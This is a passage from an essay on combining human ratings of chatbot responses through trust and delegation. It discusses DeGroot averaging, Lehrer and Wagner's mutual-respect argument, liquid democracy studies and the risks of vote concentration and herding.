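These results don't transfer easily to chatbot ratings. Groups A and B want different things, so their disagreements aren't random errors around a shared truth. Even on factual questions, most raters will have no opinion about most responses. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies a version of the model in which many people start without an opinion, and finds that networks that would use everyone's information in the standard model may then use only a fraction of it.

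Evidence from real people supports averaging, but mostly when their judgments are independent. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that only 6 of 2,231 players made better predictions than the crowd. Most of the benefit came from averaging one's own prediction with those of the first few other people. The groups were chosen at random, though, and the post warns that friends' information may overlap.

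People are also influenced by opinions they can see. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which comments that already had a positive vote were more likely to get another. People also find it hard to correct for repetition. In laboratory experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv, cited by Golub and Jackson, participants in three-person networks revised their opinions fairly well in some situations, but did worse when they had to evaluate repeated observations or indirect information of uncertain origin. A rating project would therefore do better to collect everyone's ratings before showing raters each other's, and leave any averaging to the software.

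### Does respect commit people to the result?

DeGroot's model shows what happens if people keep averaging. In their 1981 book, *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued that people who respect one another's judgment are rationally committed to the result. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

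1. If Ana thinks Ben is a reasonable judge of a question, she should give his opinion some weight. Ignoring him would amount to giving him a weight of zero, which is dogmatic.
2. If she gives him weight and still disagrees, her position is uncomfortable. She believes one thing while admitting that someone who is usually right about such matters believes another.
3. She can remove the tension by moving toward his opinion, in proportion to her respect for him.
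4. If they still disagree afterwards, the same reasoning applies again, until no disagreement remains.

Lehrer concluded that if such people still disagree, they have failed to share information, they are dogmatic, or they do not understand the mathematics. In *Consensus in art and science*, he also notes that convergence depended on how the community's members were connected.

One objection is that the argument binds only people who already accept the model. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, for example, thinks people may keep their view when an equally good judge disagrees, unless they have independent evidence that they are the one who is wrong. Lehrer and Wagner can reply that a group would never reach a decision if all its members kept their views in this way. That is a good practical reason to compromise, but it doesn't make the compromise more likely to be true.

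The rounds after the first are harder to justify. Once Ana has taken Ben's opinion into account, his later change of mind may give her no new evidence about the question, because he may simply have moved toward her view. Further rounds count the same evidence again and give more influence to whoever moves least.

Lehrer and Wagner offer another interpretation, in which each round uses a different kind of judgment. One round reflects how well people know the subject, the next how well they recognize experts, the next how well they recognize people who recognize experts, and so on. Unlike MoleTrust and EigenTrust, this interpretation would separate people's own reliability from their skill at choosing whom to trust. But Martini and colleagues object that nobody can make the higher-level judgments, and that these should count for less because people are worse at them. The personal trust score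 in the first section gives higher levels less weight, but its scores differ from person to person.

It is also unclear what the weights mean. If Ana estimates a quantity at 100, Ben estimates it at 10,000, and they respect each other equally, the ordinary average is 5,050. The geometric average, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 1,000. Respect alone gives no reason to prefer either, but a statistical model can. For example, if both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives four times as much weight to the person whose errors are typically half as large. But then a single calculation gives the best answer, so repeated averaging is unnecessary. Martini and colleagues add that research on expert judgment usually finds no positive link between how expert people seem and how well they perform.

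Martini and colleagues think the model works better for values and tastes. When friends choose a restaurant, a weight can represent how much one person cares about agreeing with another. Weighted averaging then follows fairly naturally, and so does repeating it, because the friends still want to agree after the first round. If one friend hardly changes her position, the others may conclude that she has a strong preference and give way. Martini and colleagues recognize that this could look like a "covert dictatorship". They reply that when a vegan insists on a certain restaurant, her friends can't distinguish a strong preference from an unwillingness to accommodate them, and should respect her wishes either way.

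That is reasonable among friends but dangerous on a rating site, where an advertiser can refuse to budge just as a vegan can. It also assumes people want to reach agreement, but raters who have never met have little reason to care whether they like the same jokes.

### Passing on votes instead of opinions

Liquid democracy uses chains of trust without any averaging. People can vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can either cast it or delegate it again. Lewis Carroll proposed a version in 1884, and several political parties and online organizations now use it.

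Because each vote stops at a direct voter, a closed cluster can't take over the whole group's influence. If A6 delegates to F1, the fakes gain only A6's vote and those of anyone who delegated to A6. But delegation is all or nothing. If B's three raters all delegate to A1, X gets all nine votes, although B's raters may have trusted A1 only slightly more than themselves. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) avoids this by letting people split a vote among several delegates, which brings the system closer to DeGroot's. It also describes a central method for choosing the shares that make the group most accurate.

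The main worry is that a few delegates collect most of the votes. Kling and colleagues studied the German Pirate Party's platform, LiquidFeedback, where 13,836 users cast about 499,000 votes between 2010 and 2013. Only 38 people ever had more than 100 delegations, but delegations became more unequally distributed over time. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes a professor who received so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree.

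But these delegates changed fewer decisions than they could have. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of outcomes stayed the same. Powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. The researchers suspect that public voting and the risk of losing delegations restrained them. A chatbot's raters would feel less of that pressure if their ratings were private.

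Delegates also weren't especially similar to the people who chose them. Before a delegation, the two had agreed on 61% of proposals, compared with 51% for a random pair. That fits the idea that trust and similarity differ, but it also means a delegate may vote in ways the person who chose them would not have.

More recently, Hall's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* examined 18 organizations whose members vote with cryptocurrency tokens, covering more than 250,000 voters. Members had delegated only about 17% of the voting power, and delegates voted on 33% of proposals on average. The largest delegates usually held a small share of all tokens but a larger share of the votes cast, because so many tokens went unused. Similarly, a few active raters could decide most questions in a trust graph because others don't take part.

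Concentrating votes can make a group less accurate even when everyone delegates to a better judge. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to one person who is right 80% of the time, the group is right only 80% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a more general theorem by Kahng and others, which shows that when people choose delegates using only information about their own contacts, no rule can guarantee both that delegation sometimes helps and that it never does appreciable harm in large groups.

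*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* reaches a more favorable result by changing the assumptions. Anyone may delegate to anyone else, and people choose independently. Their only bias, if any, is toward more competent delegates. Under several versions of this model, no delegate is likely to collect a fixed share of the votes as the group grows, and delegation meets both goals.

Independence is again the weak point. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) simulated 150 voters who arrived one at a time and could delegate to people who had themselves delegated. When newcomers could see and follow earlier choices, nearly all the votes ended up with one delegate. When those choices were hidden, power stayed spread across about ten delegates, and the largest held about 24%. Li and Pournaras had to assume how strong the herding would be, since no experiment has measured it for delegation.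 Still, a rating project could easily copy the remedy of hiding delegations until voting ends.

Other remedies directly limit the concentration of power. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes that people name several acceptable delegates and let an algorithm choose among them to keep the largest vote total held by any delegate low. The paper argues that a balance of power is desirable even if powerful delegates behave responsibly.

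Long chains may be less of a problem than they seem. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Liquid Democracy*, point out that people can vote directly at any time, which cuts the chain. If everyone delegates with probability $p$, someone at the end of a chain of $\ell$ delegators has an expected weight of

$$1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{\ell}$$

With $p = 0.5$, even an endless chain adds only one expected vote. But a thousand people who each delegate directly to the same person add 500 expected votes, so this limits the power someone can gain through a long chain, but not the power they can gain from many direct delegations.

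Their measure also ignores any trust that returns to a person it has already passed through. Ignoring such trust in personal trust scores would defeat the loop attack described in the section on EigenTrust and EigenKarma.

### One ordering for everyone, or one for each person

Shared and personal rewards both give each user a consistent ranking. Repeated averaging adds agreement between users, but it can make the result unstable.

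Suppose groups A and B trust only themselves, and then B's raters give A one thousandth of their trust. After unlimited averaging, X scores 1 for everyone. If A's raters had instead given B one thousandth of their trust, Y would score 1 for everyone. If both groups had done this, they would have equal influence and Z would win. When raters keep a weight of 0.2 on their first view, B's trust in A raises B's score for X only from 0 to 0.004, and each group keeps its favorite.

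The agreement may also exist only in the calculation. Martini and colleagues distinguish a consensus, in which people have changed their minds, from a compromise, in which they accept a procedure but keep their own views. If software computes a score of 0.75 for X from everyone's trust weights, the raters in group B may still think X is worthless. A user from that group would then get an answer that nobody in the group wants, as under pooling.

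The case for averaging until everyone agrees is weakest on matters of fact, where users most need the same answer. A developer could instead test raters on questions with known answers and weight their judgments once, by accuracy. The case is stronger for tastes, although users can have different answers there. One or two rounds of averaging would let them benefit from the people they trust without giving everyone the same ranking. In the example, group B would get Y after one round and Z after two.
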